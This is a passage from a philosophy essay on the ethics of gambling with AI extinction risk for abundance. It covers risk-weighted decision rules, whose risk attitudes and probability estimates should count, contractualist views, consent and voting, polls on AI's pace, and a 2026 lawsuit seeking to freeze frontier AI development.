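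Pettigrew finds that this result holds across large changes in the probability of extinction and in how much the donor can affect it. It is less secure if the money would also make a surviving civilisation happier, or if art and knowledge add value to a happy future without a matching loss in a miserable one. He also argues, based on other people's risk aversion, that even someone who is neutral about risk should hasten extinction. He does not advise anyone to act on either argument, and says he doesn't know which premise to give up. Many readers will take the conclusion as evidence against Buchak's rule as a guide to moral choices, or against the longtermist view of what is good.

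The same effect appears in a smaller example where misery has a utility of −1, extinction 0 and happiness 1, and r(q) = q².

| Option | Misery | Extinction | Happiness | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less misery | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Less extinction | 20% | 38% | 42% | 0.22 | −0.18 |
| Certain extinction | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The first option scores −1 + 0.9² + 0.3² = −0.10, and the second −1 + 0.8² + 0.42² = −0.18. The second has the higher expected utility and a much lower chance of extinction, but the rule ranks it below the first because misery is twice as likely. The rule ranks certain extinction, which scores 0, above both. If misery is instead no worse than extinction and also has a utility of 0, the scores become 0.09 and 0.18. The second option then ranks above the first, and certain extinction ranks last.

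So whether a gamble is worth taking under this rule depends on whether extinction is the worst possible outcome and, if it isn't, on which option makes the worst outcome more likely. When a is 2, the break-even extinction risk was 29%. If the gamble also brings a 5% chance of a miserable future worth −1, the break-even risk falls to 21%. If the status quo carries that 5% chance and the gamble would remove it, the break-even risk rises to 37%. For example, a cautious person who worries about lasting tyranny must judge whether advanced AI would make tyranny more or less likely before she can decide whether to accept AI.

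## Whose attitude to risk and whose probabilities should count

The calculations so far have each used one risk function and one probability of extinction. People differ in both, and an extinction gamble exposes everyone, including those who would refuse it. Whoever decides for everyone has to choose an attitude to risk and a value of p that many of the people affected would reject.

### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

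Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself. But Buchak thinks that if we don't know which risks he is willing to take, we should give him ice, even if we would choose heat for ourselves. We may use heat only if a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

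Buchak generalises this into the Risk Principle, which says that when we decide for another person, we should use his attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. That way, no reasonable person could reject our choice as too risky. She treats attitudes to risk differently from tastes. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, that is a reason to buy chocolate for someone whose taste we don't know. But she thinks most people's willingness to take a risk isn't reason enough to impose it on him when a sizeable minority would not take it.

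*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. A 50% chance of doing better then gets a weight of 1/6. If the risk function is a power of q, the power must be about 2.6, and the break-even risk is about 24% when a is 2 and about 59% when a is 10. An improvement in life of less than 3% is still enough to make a 1% risk acceptable.

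So the principle alone doesn't forbid the gamble. But these figures depend on the shape of the function. We can infer little about how to weigh a 1% risk from a judgement about a 50-50 gamble, and a function that gives a probability of 1/2 a weight of 1/6 could also fall steeply just below certainty.

### From one person to a whole population

Buchak has extended the principle to decisions that mainly affect future people, such as climate policy. We don't know their attitudes to risk, so she concludes that we should be very cautious on their behalf. Pettigrew uses a related rule for groups in his argument for hastening extinction. He averages the risk functions of everyone affected and gives more weight to the more cautious ones.

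Suppose a is 2, Ann is neutral about risk and Bob's risk function is q⁵. Ann would accept a risk of up to 50%, and Bob up to 13%. Averaging their functions equally gives a break-even risk of about 25%, and counting Bob's function three times as heavily as Ann's lowers it to about 17%.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, see no good reason to give extra weight to cautious attitudes to risk. Doing so means taking the complaint that we were too bold more seriously than the complaint that we were too timid, and Buchak concedes that only our intuitions about particular cases support this. Pettigrew gives the case of hikers roped together in bad weather. Their leader can't consult them but knows that a few are cautious enough to want to turn back, and most of us think she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that a duty not to expose people to serious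 harm without their consent explains this judgment more naturally. The same duty explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has consented, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

They suggest two rules that are more even-handed. One averages all reasonable attitudes. The other ranks one option above another only if every reasonable attitude does. If reasonable attitudes ran from neutrality to Buchak's limit and a were 2, the second rule would accept the gamble at risks below 24%, reject it above 50% and give no ranking in between.

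The asymmetry they criticise matters more for the extinction gamble than for the shoulder case, because people also die if society turns the gamble down. Someone with five years left to live who then dies of old age could complain that the decision was too cautious.

### Respecting each person or pursuing the total

We can apply people's attitudes to risk to a group either by starting with each person's prospects or by adding up everyone's welfare in each state and applying a single risk function to the totals. The order matters under Buchak's rule, as we saw with Nebel's three options. Mogensen asks which order respects people's attitudes, using the example of two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the Allais preferences.

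| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Plan E: Beom-seok | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Plan F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Plan F: Beom-seok | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Both therefore prefer F, which gives Afryea the certain million and Beom-seok a chance of the larger prize. But in every column the two plans give the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which, so anyone who cares impartially about outcomes should be indifferent between them.

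Mogensen argues that if we defer to people's attitudes to risk out of respect for them, we must choose F, since each of them wants it. But consequentialists can't choose F for that reason, because they choose solely by how good the outcomes are. He finds it hard to see why they would defer to anyone's attitude to risk at all. Deferring out of respect fits better with moral theories on which we must be able to justify our actions to each person.

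Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that a theory of the good tells us what to aim for but not how much risk to take in pursuing it, so our risk function has to come from elsewhere. He thinks we must justify to people our choice of that function, rather than the decision it leads to. Suppose Asa and Bea can each have 2 for certain, or a gamble can give one of them 5 and the other nothing. Both are cautious and prefer the certain 2. The gamble gives a total of 5 whoever wins, while the certain option gives 4, so Pettigrew accepts that a utilitarian with any attitude to risk should impose the gamble on them.

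Mogensen finds this unpersuasive. If Afryea asks why we chose E, we can say that it maximised total welfare by the risk function she shares with Beom-seok. But the same is true of F, and would be true under any risk function, so in giving this answer we show no regard for her attitude in particular. This seems a strong reply, because we don't need to consult people about risk if we want only the best total. If we consult them out of respect, we can hardly ignore what they all say.

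The dispute again does not arise in the basic extinction gamble, because everyone shares the same fate. If a is 2 for both Ann and Bob, their break-even risk is about 25% whichever order we use.

### When everyone prefers the option that will turn out worse

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl (2020) found a sharper conflict when people's attitudes to risk differ. As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises it, we must sometimes choose between an act that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse. For example, suppose Ann is cautious, with a risk function of q², Bob is bold, with a risk function of √q, and a coin toss decides what they get.

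| | Option 1: heads | Option 1: tails | Option 2: heads | Option 2: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

Option 1 gives the safe prospect to Ann and the risky one to Bob. Ann values option 1 at 4 and option 2 at 3, while Bob values them at about 7.1 and 4.5. Both prefer option 1, so it is better by ex ante Pareto. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the better-off person under option 2 has half a unit more than the better-off person under option 1, and the same is true of the worse-off person. Utilitarians and egalitarians should therefore agree that option 2 has the better outcome in both states, which makes it better by statewise dominance.

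Pettigrew would give up ex ante Pareto here, as he does for Asa and Bea. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh keep the principle in the form "what is in everyone's interest is better", but deny that attitudes to risk show what is in someone's interest. On their view, Ann may rationally prefer option 1 even if it is not better for her. In their example, giving people the prospects they prefer would burden a third party. It would be hard to justify that burden to him if the pattern of benefits were the same either way.

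Cibinel gives up welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters in judging an outcome. His argument uses the two medicines introduced at the start, one of which fully cures one patient at random while the other half cures both. If both patients are bold, they prefer the first medicine, so by ex ante Pareto it is better. By dominance, at least one of its two possible outcomes must then be better than the outcome in which both patients are half cured, and by impartiality both outcomes must be. If both patients are cautious, the same steps show that the half cure is the better outcome. Each outcome gives the patients the same well-being whether they are bold or cautious, so something other than well-being must affect how good the outcomes are.

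Cibinel's 2022 paper proposes an account based on complaints. The account is appealing because a patient left ill by a gamble he would have refused seems to have a complaint that a willing gambler lacks. But in later work Cibinel proves that views of this general kind either fail to give welfare its proper importance or give some people priority over others because of their attitudes to risk, even when a choice involves no risk.

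These conflicts need at least two people whose fortunes can come apart. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find one that also arises in a fully shared gamble, because it concerns how well off each person is. They consider three principles:

1. If one person's situation is at least as good as another's in every state, it is at least as good overall.
2. Between two prospects for the same person, the better one is the one with the higher expected utility for her.
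3. When nothing is uncertain, attitudes to risk make no difference to how well off people are.

The earlier case of Ann and Bob shows why the three principles are incompatible. The two are equally well off, with or without abundance, but her a is 2 and his is only 1.25 because he is more cautious. At an extinction risk of 20%, he is indifferent between the gamble and the status quo, while she prefers the gamble. The third principle implies that Ann in abundance is as well off as Bob in abundance, and that Ann dead is as badly off as Bob dead. The first principle then implies that the gamble is as good for her as for him. The status quo is also equally good for both. Since the gamble and the status quo are equally good for Bob, they must be equally good for Ann too, which contradicts the second principle because she prefers the gamble.

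Fleurbaey and Zuber examine the consequences of giving up each principle. If we give up the first, we can compare people by replacing each risky prospect with the certain outcome that the person finds equally good. But suppose Ann is now the cautious one and her utility is the square root of her income. An even chance of 100 or 4 is worth a certain 36 to her. Bob is neutral about risk, so an even chance of 99 or 3 is worth 51 to him. We would have to call Ann worse off although she will have more than Bob whatever happens. Harsanyi's approach gives up the third principle, since he compares people's well-being using their choices between lotteries even when no risk is present. That is why Ann's boldness could count in his sum as a reason to endanger Bob. If we give up the second principle, we can judge everybody's prospects by one attitude to risk, but we would then be overruling people about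 risks to their own lives.

### People whose attitudes depend on the choice

Choices about the distant future affect who will be born, and so what attitudes to risk they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up timid. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up bold. Whichever child she has, deferring to that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice, because timidity favours the safe option and boldness favours the gamble.

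The extinction gamble could work in a similar way. If people raised in abundance tended to be bold and people raised without it tended to be cautious, each generation would approve of the choice that had produced it. If the tendencies were reversed, each generation would condemn that choice. Neither pattern would help people decide whether to take the gamble.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that judging each option only by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it also fails. Suppose a child will have an even chance of a good or a bad life wherever its parents settle. In a suburb, the good life is worth 10.5 and the bad one 0.5, and the child will have Ann's cautious risk function. In the city centre, the lives are worth 10 and 0, and the child will have Bob's bold one. The prospect is worth 3 to the suburban child and about 7.1 to the city child. By this standard, the parents should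 move to the city, even though both the good life and the bad life are slightly worse there.

Mogensen's more basic objection is that someone who would exist in only some of the outcomes has no level of well-being in the others, so her prospects as a whole have no value that we could respect. We could count only people who are certain to exist, which he considers reasonable, but then respect for people's attitudes to risk would have almost no bearing on the long-run future. We could instead give non-existence a value of zero, but he finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of well-being. Caution on behalf of future generations may still be right, but it seems the Risk Principle can't explain why.

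Kowalczyk and Venkatesh deny that we should hasten extinction to avoid a long and miserable future, even if we should be very cautious. Whatever our attitude to risk, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, if both reduce the chance of misery by the same amount. Voluntary extinction is also improbable because people want children, and violent means might backfire, leaving survivors in the kind of world that the plan was supposed to prevent.

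### Different probabilities

Disagreement about p creates a different problem for Harsanyi. Suppose Ann thinks the gamble would succeed with probability q_A and Bob thinks it would succeed with probability q_B. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, a small benefit to Ann counts for w_A × q_A in the success state and w_A × (1 − q_A) in the failure state. Bob's benefits count in the proportion q_B to 1 − q_B. But if society also maximises expected utility, it must use a single probability of success, q, and weigh the two states in the proportion q to 1 − q whoever benefits. Both conditions can hold for every possible prospect only if q_A, q_B and q are all equal.

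The premises are compatible if Ann and Bob have the same utilities. Whatever benefits one then benefits the other, so only the combined weight of each state matters, and society can use a weighted average of their probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that, for two people, the premises otherwise conflict except in the trivial case where the two never agree about anything. The conflict remains even if society only has to respect statewise dominance instead of maximizing expected utility.

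One might instead deny that society should judge distributions of income in the same way in every state, though Mongin and Pivato reject this option. They give the example of a climate so extreme that it nearly destroys life on Earth, in which it would hardly matter who was richer. Extinction is an even clearer case. But if society's judgments about distribution can vary between states, its probabilities can't be determined from its choices.

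Disagreement about probabilities causes fewer problems in the basic extinction gamble, because everyone hopes for the same state. If a is the same for everyone, and Ann puts p at 1% and Bob at 39%, society can use the average, 20%. If both estimates are below the break-even risk, the average is too.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A problem arises when people hope for different states. Mongin and Pivato describe a project that would give one person 20 and cost another 10 in the first state, and do the reverse in the second. Each person thinks the state that favours him has a 60% chance. Both therefore expect a gain of 8 and approve, but for incompatible reasons. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In this example, a utilitarian would also approve, but because the project produces a net benefit of 10 in either state, not because both people approve.

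In a race, the same kind of agreement can leave everyone worse off. Two rivals are developing a dangerous technology, and each has a utility of 1 under the status quo. The winner would get 1.7 and the loser 0.2, unless the race ends in extinction, which gives both 0.

| | First rival's utility | Second rival's utility | Total | Probability, according to the first | Probability, according to the second |
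|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wins | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second wins | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No race | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – |

Each rival expects a utility of 0.8 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.38 from racing and prefers to race. Yet the race reduces their total utility whatever the outcome. If we average their beliefs, each has a 45% chance of winning and an expected utility of only about 0.86. If the rivals shared the same beliefs, the race could not be worthwhile for both, because their expected utilities would add up to at most 1.9.

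The rivals already agree on p, the risk of extinction, so settling its value would not stop them from racing. If the risk is 10%, racing looks worthwhile to a rival who thinks her chance of winning is above about 55%, though the two can't both have a chance that high. Their agreement also doesn't account for the interests of everyone else the race might kill.

### Repairing the Pareto principle

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) proposed applying ex ante Pareto only when people agree on the probability of every event that determines their outcomes. The rivals disagree about who will win, so their unanimity no longer counts. Mongin and Pivato explain that, with this restriction, the rest of Harsanyi's premises imply that society adds up people's utilities for outcomes and averages their probabilities. A society that evaluated the race this way would reject it.

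But agreement on a probability can also be misleading, as this example, adapted from Mongin and Pivato, shows. There are three possible states, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%, and the gamble causes extinction only in the second. Ann privately learns that the third state is not the true one, and Bob privately learns that the first is not. Each now puts the risk of extinction at about 4%. If a is 2, both want to go ahead. The average of their estimates is also about 4%, and the restricted principle supports the gamble because they agree. If they pooled their evidence, they would know that the second state was the true one and that the gamble would kill them.

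Another repair, by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), still requires everyone to approve, but also requires that there be some single belief on which everyone would gain. The race fails this test, but the test can be lenient. Suppose Ann has an a of 1.1 and puts p at 5%, while Bob has an a of 10 and puts p at 85%. Both accept the gamble, and both would gain if Ann were right, so it passes. But if Bob were right, Ann's prospects would be terrible. A stricter rule could require that everyone gain on each person's estimate, and this gamble would fail.

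A third response is to abandon ex ante Pareto whenever beliefs differ and let the evaluator use her own best estimate. Its defenders say that people have authority over what is good for them but not over the facts. This seems right when the evaluator has better evidence. Mongin and Pivato also report an objection by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse. An outcome that is final in one description may contain further uncertainty in a more detailed one, so an evaluator who keeps refining her description could keep reversing her ranking.

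Pettigrew doubts that evidence always settles which probabilities to use. He imagines that Asa thinks a stock index has a 50% chance of rising and Bea thinks it has a 25% chance, although they have the same evidence and neither is unreasonable. A gamble will produce 5 if the index rises and 0 if it doesn't, while the safe option produces 2. The gamble is worth 2.5 by Asa's estimate and 1.25 by Bea's. Pettigrew suggests using probabilities that we can justify to both, perhaps some combination of theirs. A simple average makes the gamble worth about 1.9, slightly less than the safe option.

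Pettigrew thinks differences in belief and in attitude to risk should be treated the same way. In practice, though, Asa and Bea can improve their estimates by sharing what they know, and will eventually see whether the index rose, while Ann and Bob can't find out whose attitude to risk is right by sharing evidence. It therefore seems easier to justify overruling people about p than about how much risk to run.

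### How far beliefs about extinction differ

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a wide range of opinions about AI. Some people expect it to bring almost unimaginable wealth, others expect it to lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and a middle group, which includes many economists, thinks both predictions are greatly exaggerated.

Surveys find a similar spread. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked subsets of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, the median estimate that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI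 experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed widely, which suggests that their disagreement did not come only from information that one group had and the other lacked. Both studies predate today's AI systems, so they are better evidence of how much people disagree than of what they now believe.

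None of these figures is exactly the p of the gamble. The first survey includes disempowerment, which people might survive. The tournament's figure also depends on the chance that someone builds such an AI by 2100. Growiec and Prettner distinguish the probability of extinction this century from the probability of extinction if transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI here means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. If extinction from AI has a 5% chance overall and such AI has a 50% chance of arriving, the risk if it does arrive is 10%.

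How much the disagreement over the risk matters depends on how the outcomes are valued. An expected utility maximiser with an a of 2 would accept a risk of 0.38%, 3% or 10%, so she doesn't need to know which estimate is right. But if she values extinction at −8, her break-even risk is only 10%, and about half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at least that high under some wordings of the question.

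## Whether people who were not asked can be put at risk

Suppose everyone agreed that p was 5% and that abundance would make their lives twice as good. The gamble would raise each person's prospects from 1 to 1.9, so it would be better by ex ante Pareto. But it wouldn't follow that anyone may impose it. Even if a surgeon is right that an operation is a patient's best chance, she must not operate if the patient refuses.

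The operation may be good for this patient because it improves his prospects. That usually gives him reason to agree to it, but not always, since he may want to be sure of attending his daughter's wedding next week. He consents only if he actually agrees, knowing the risks and free to refuse. Theories of welfare under risk can show at most that the operation is good for him. If he were unconscious, his doctors would have to go by what he had reason to want. AI developers can't use that justification for most adults, because most adults are conscious and able to answer.

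### A veto for each person

In medicine, each patient decides for himself. If the same rule covered a risk that everyone shares, each person would have a veto. Häggström, drawing on a 2006 paper by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, explains that hardly any project that affects many people could then go ahead, and the technological progress that has made the world richer would stop. If people have no veto, Hansson thinks we shouldn't speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". The nearest comparison Häggström finds is geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, which Wong discussed in 2016 and which could also affect almost everyone on the planet.

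If each of the world's eight billion people could veto a project, one that only one person in a million opposed would still face 8,000 vetoes. Such a rule would stop even projects much safer than crossing a road. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit engineering on this scale, but he doesn't think this entitles AI companies to go ahead without any consent.

People who are put at risk without being asked can have a complaint even if they have no veto. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, describes the view that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, one that strong enough reasons can override. He doesn't rely on rights himself, but he agrees that whoever imposes a risk must justify it to the people exposed, and that larger benefits to others may not be enough. In the literature he reviews, the relevant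 factors include the size of the possible harm, whether the people exposed consent, whether they might also benefit, and who makes the decision. The extinction gamble is hard to justify on the first two, because it could kill everyone and many of them have not been asked. It is easier to justify on the third, since everyone who might die might also gain. The developers who decide would die with everyone else if it failed, but they would probably gain more than most people if it succeeded.

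The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, but says his limit is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. If Aaronson could run the 2% risk alone, like the hermit in one of Knutsson's examples who goes swimming although he might drown, others would have little reason to object. But a risk of human extinction would also fall on everyone else, including people whose own limit was 0.1%.

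### Compensation

When people can't opt out of a risk, the law often entitles them to compensation if they are harmed. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, but have to pay for the injuries they cause. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* observes that people often consider such payments necessary to justify permitting risky activities that benefit society.

After extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. The threat of having to pay normally gives companies a reason to be careful, but it would disappear because no court would be left to enforce a claim. Abundance can't serve as the compensation, because people would receive it only if the gamble succeeded and nobody needed compensating.

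Developers could pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Everyone would then have had some benefit even if the gamble failed, but they would still have had no choice about taking part. A worker offered extra pay for a dangerous job can turn it down, while someone who returned the developers' payment would still face the risk.

### Justifying the risk to each person

If we can't get everyone's actual consent, we can ask whether each person has reason to agree. This is roughly the approach of contractualism, the moral theory most closely associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time and don't add them up, so they would save one person from death rather than any number of people from a mild headache.

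Contractualists disagree about how to measure complaints under risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the disagreement with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save them all, but each child will lose the use of one leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the other children.

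On the ex post view, we compare the complaints of the people who end up harmed. About 1,000 children will die if we use the second vaccine, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so we should use the first. On the ex ante view, which Frick defends, we weight each complaint by the probability of the harm. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the first only 8, so we should use the second. Frick argues that we would clearly choose the second vaccine for any one child considered alone. Whatever happened, we could tell each child that we had done what was best for them when we had to choose. Scanlon has moved away from the ex post view and credits Frick's argument.

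This argument applies to the extinction gamble only if two conditions hold. The gamble must improve each person's prospects, so p must be below everyone's break-even risk. We must also have done our best for each person on the evidence we had. Frick allows us to act without knowing which children a vaccine will fail to protect, but only if finding out would take more than anyone can reasonably expect of us. By this standard, developers who could learn much more about p from another year of safety research can't yet justify the gamble to anybody.

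The ex post view is harder to apply. In the vaccine case it is practically certain that some children will die, whereas an extinction gamble with a p of 5% will probably harm nobody. If we ignored the probabilities, we would compare what people lose if the gamble fails, which is 1, with what they miss if we decline a gamble that would have succeeded, which is a − 1. We would then have to decline at any risk if a were below 2 and accept at almost any risk if it were above 2. Neither is credible. A more sensible version multiplies each complaint by the probability of the state in which it arises. We should then accept if

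(1 − p)(a − 1) > p,

which is the same as (1 − p)a > 1. When everyone has the same amount to gain and shares the same fate, both views therefore give the break-even risk we started with.

Ex ante contractualism and Harsanyi's sum can disagree in the earlier example of the old person and the young person, who have 5 and 60 years left and would each gain 20 from success. At a 40% risk, the young person's loss of 12 expected years is a stronger complaint than the old person's missed gain of 10, so an ex ante contractualist should decline. The two complaints are equal at a risk of about 38%, which is the most the contractualist should accept. Harsanyi's sum gives the same limit if there are equal numbers of old and young people. Adding more old people raises Harsanyi's limit but not the contractualist's, even with a thousand old people for every young one.

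On the ex post view, the strongest complaint if the gamble fails is the young person's loss of 60 years. If the gamble is declined but would have succeeded, the strongest complaint is the loss of 20 years. Weighted by probability, these complaints are equal at a risk of 25%, which is also the risk at which the young person breaks even. So in this example the ex post view gives more protection to the person with the most to lose.

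### Whether the gamble sacrifices anyone

The usual objection to the ex ante view is that it lets us sacrifice one person for the sake of many. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box or at the other 25, and if we refuse, he will kill all 26. Firing at the ordinary box would kill the person inside. The heavy glass would stop the bullets but crack, and the splinters would disfigure the people inside, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, all contractualists agree that we should save her.

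Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that any of the hostages might be in the weak one. Each hostage can expect about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and about 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, we should therefore let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why hiding who is in there should make this acceptable, and it is hard to disagree with him.

This objection has no force against a fully shared extinction gamble. A particular person behind the opaque glass will die so that others can avoid a lesser harm. In the gamble, nobody is in Zeta's position, because if people learned the truth, they would all learn the same thing, that everyone will flourish or everyone will die.

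A plan to kill 97% of people, chosen by lot, so that the rest can live for 1,400 years would slightly raise everyone's life expectancy, so an ex ante contractualist has no complaint against it. Judging the plan ex post, by how each person actually fares, doesn't automatically rule it out. Each person killed would lose 40 years, but if we decline the plan, each person who would have survived misses out on 1,360 years. To reject the plan, we must say that being killed gives someone a stronger complaint than missing out on a much larger benefit.

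Two other proposals fall between these views. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should reduce complaints according to objective risk, rather than risk given what we know. If the facts already settle who is in the weak box, Zeta's complaint keeps its full strength even when we can't see her. But if the facts about a new AI system already settle whether it will kill us, the objective risk may be close to 0 or 1, and developers can't find out which in time to act on it. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On this view, people could object to having lived under the threat of extinction even if the gamble succeeded.

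### What a vote could authorise

Häggström thinks the public could consent collectively, through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025 he saw no sign of either condition being met.

Majorities sometimes authorise risks of death. Parliaments have conscripted soldiers and licensed nuclear power stations against the wishes of people who live nearby. The losing side usually has certain rights that no majority can remove, and it may win the next election. Extinction would end both protections. But people who vote for a shared gamble take the same risk that they impose on the minority, so they have some reason to be careful, though less if they have less to lose. In our example, at a risk of 40%, the old would vote for the gamble and the young against it, and each person would have one vote regardless of how many years they had at stake.

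A national vote also leaves out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even after a unanimous American vote, we would not know whether the other 96% agreed. An agreement between governments would cover more people, but many of those governments did not win a free election.

A worldwide vote of adults would also leave out children, who make up about three in ten people. Parents can consent for a child, but only within limits. We let them agree to a dangerous operation if the child would otherwise die, but few of us would let them expose a healthy child to a 5% risk of death in the hope of a far richer adulthood.

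In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep such AI safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and right among the signatories.

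Both conditions must be met, so a majority eager to take the risk could not lift the ban by itself. That seems right if a vote can't bind children or foreigners. But the statement doesn't define strong support, specify whose support counts, or set a figure for acceptable risk.

### What people tell pollsters

AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was about right, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a poll of voters from the same month in which half thought AI was moving too fast.

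Support for stopping is harder to measure. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a large majority for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Just over a week later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Question wording explains at least some such differences. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause on some AI research with neutral wording, while YouGov had found between 58% and 61% with its own versions of the question.

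The Future of Life Institute commissioned the most relevant poll in autumn 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), describes a survey of 2,000 adults who first read short explanations of the main terms. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. Respondents gave human extinction as one of the main reasons against advanced AI, and abundance as one of the main reasons for it. The institute campaigns on this issue, and people can easily agree to wait for proof of safety if the question doesn't mention what they might lose by waiting.

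None of these results shows how large a chance of extinction people would accept in return for abundance. People may also want AI to slow down for reasons other than extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction became a mainstream topic. It adds that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from an aircraft. That is true, but a flight offers only a journey, not abundance, and passengers can choose not to fly.

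Voters also do not seem to have authorised the risk by voting. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (discussed in Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who vote mainly on other issues have not agreed to this risk just because their candidate supports AI.

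A poll can't give consent either, because the people who answer it aren't making a decision. But it can be evidence against a claim about what people would agree to. A developer who says most people would accept the gamble if asked has to explain why so few tell pollsters they want AI to develop faster.

### The attempt to stop development in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In their complaint, they argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all", and they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings. Swenson also reports that Anthropic's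 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, which presumably includes outcomes other than extinction.

The legal argument mainly concerns harm, not consent. The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. They say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. No court had ruled on the claims when the site reported the case the next day.

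An order against these companies would not bind developers elsewhere, so it could not give everyone in the world the protection of a veto. It would also affect people who want the technology and have not agreed to wait for it.

### People who die if society declines

The most serious reply to the argument from consent is that many people die every day under the status quo, and some of them would gladly take the gamble. If we decline it because young people haven't agreed to it, we leave old people to die without their agreement. We can't use a rule against making anyone's prospects worse without their consent to choose between two options when each is worse for someone than the other.

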